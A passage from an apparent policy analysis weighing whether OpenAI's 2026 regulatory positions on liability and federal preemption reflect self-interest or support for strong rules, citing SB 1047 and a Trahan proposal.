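Self-interest better explains OpenAI's record up to July 2026, particularly the submission to the White House and the liability bill, than what followed. A company seeking the lightest rules had no need to ask for new duties during training or to endorse bills that had already passed. But the hack had damaged OpenAI's reputation, and supporting regulation was one way to repair it.

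OpenAI's positions on liability and preemption would distinguish the two explanations better than further endorsements would. If OpenAI mainly wants strong rules, it should accept a federal law that lets states go further, such as the one Trahan proposed in November. Its June agenda suggests it would not. Under Trahan's version, California could add a duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047. The state probably could not do so if Congress adopted the preemption that OpenAI described in June.
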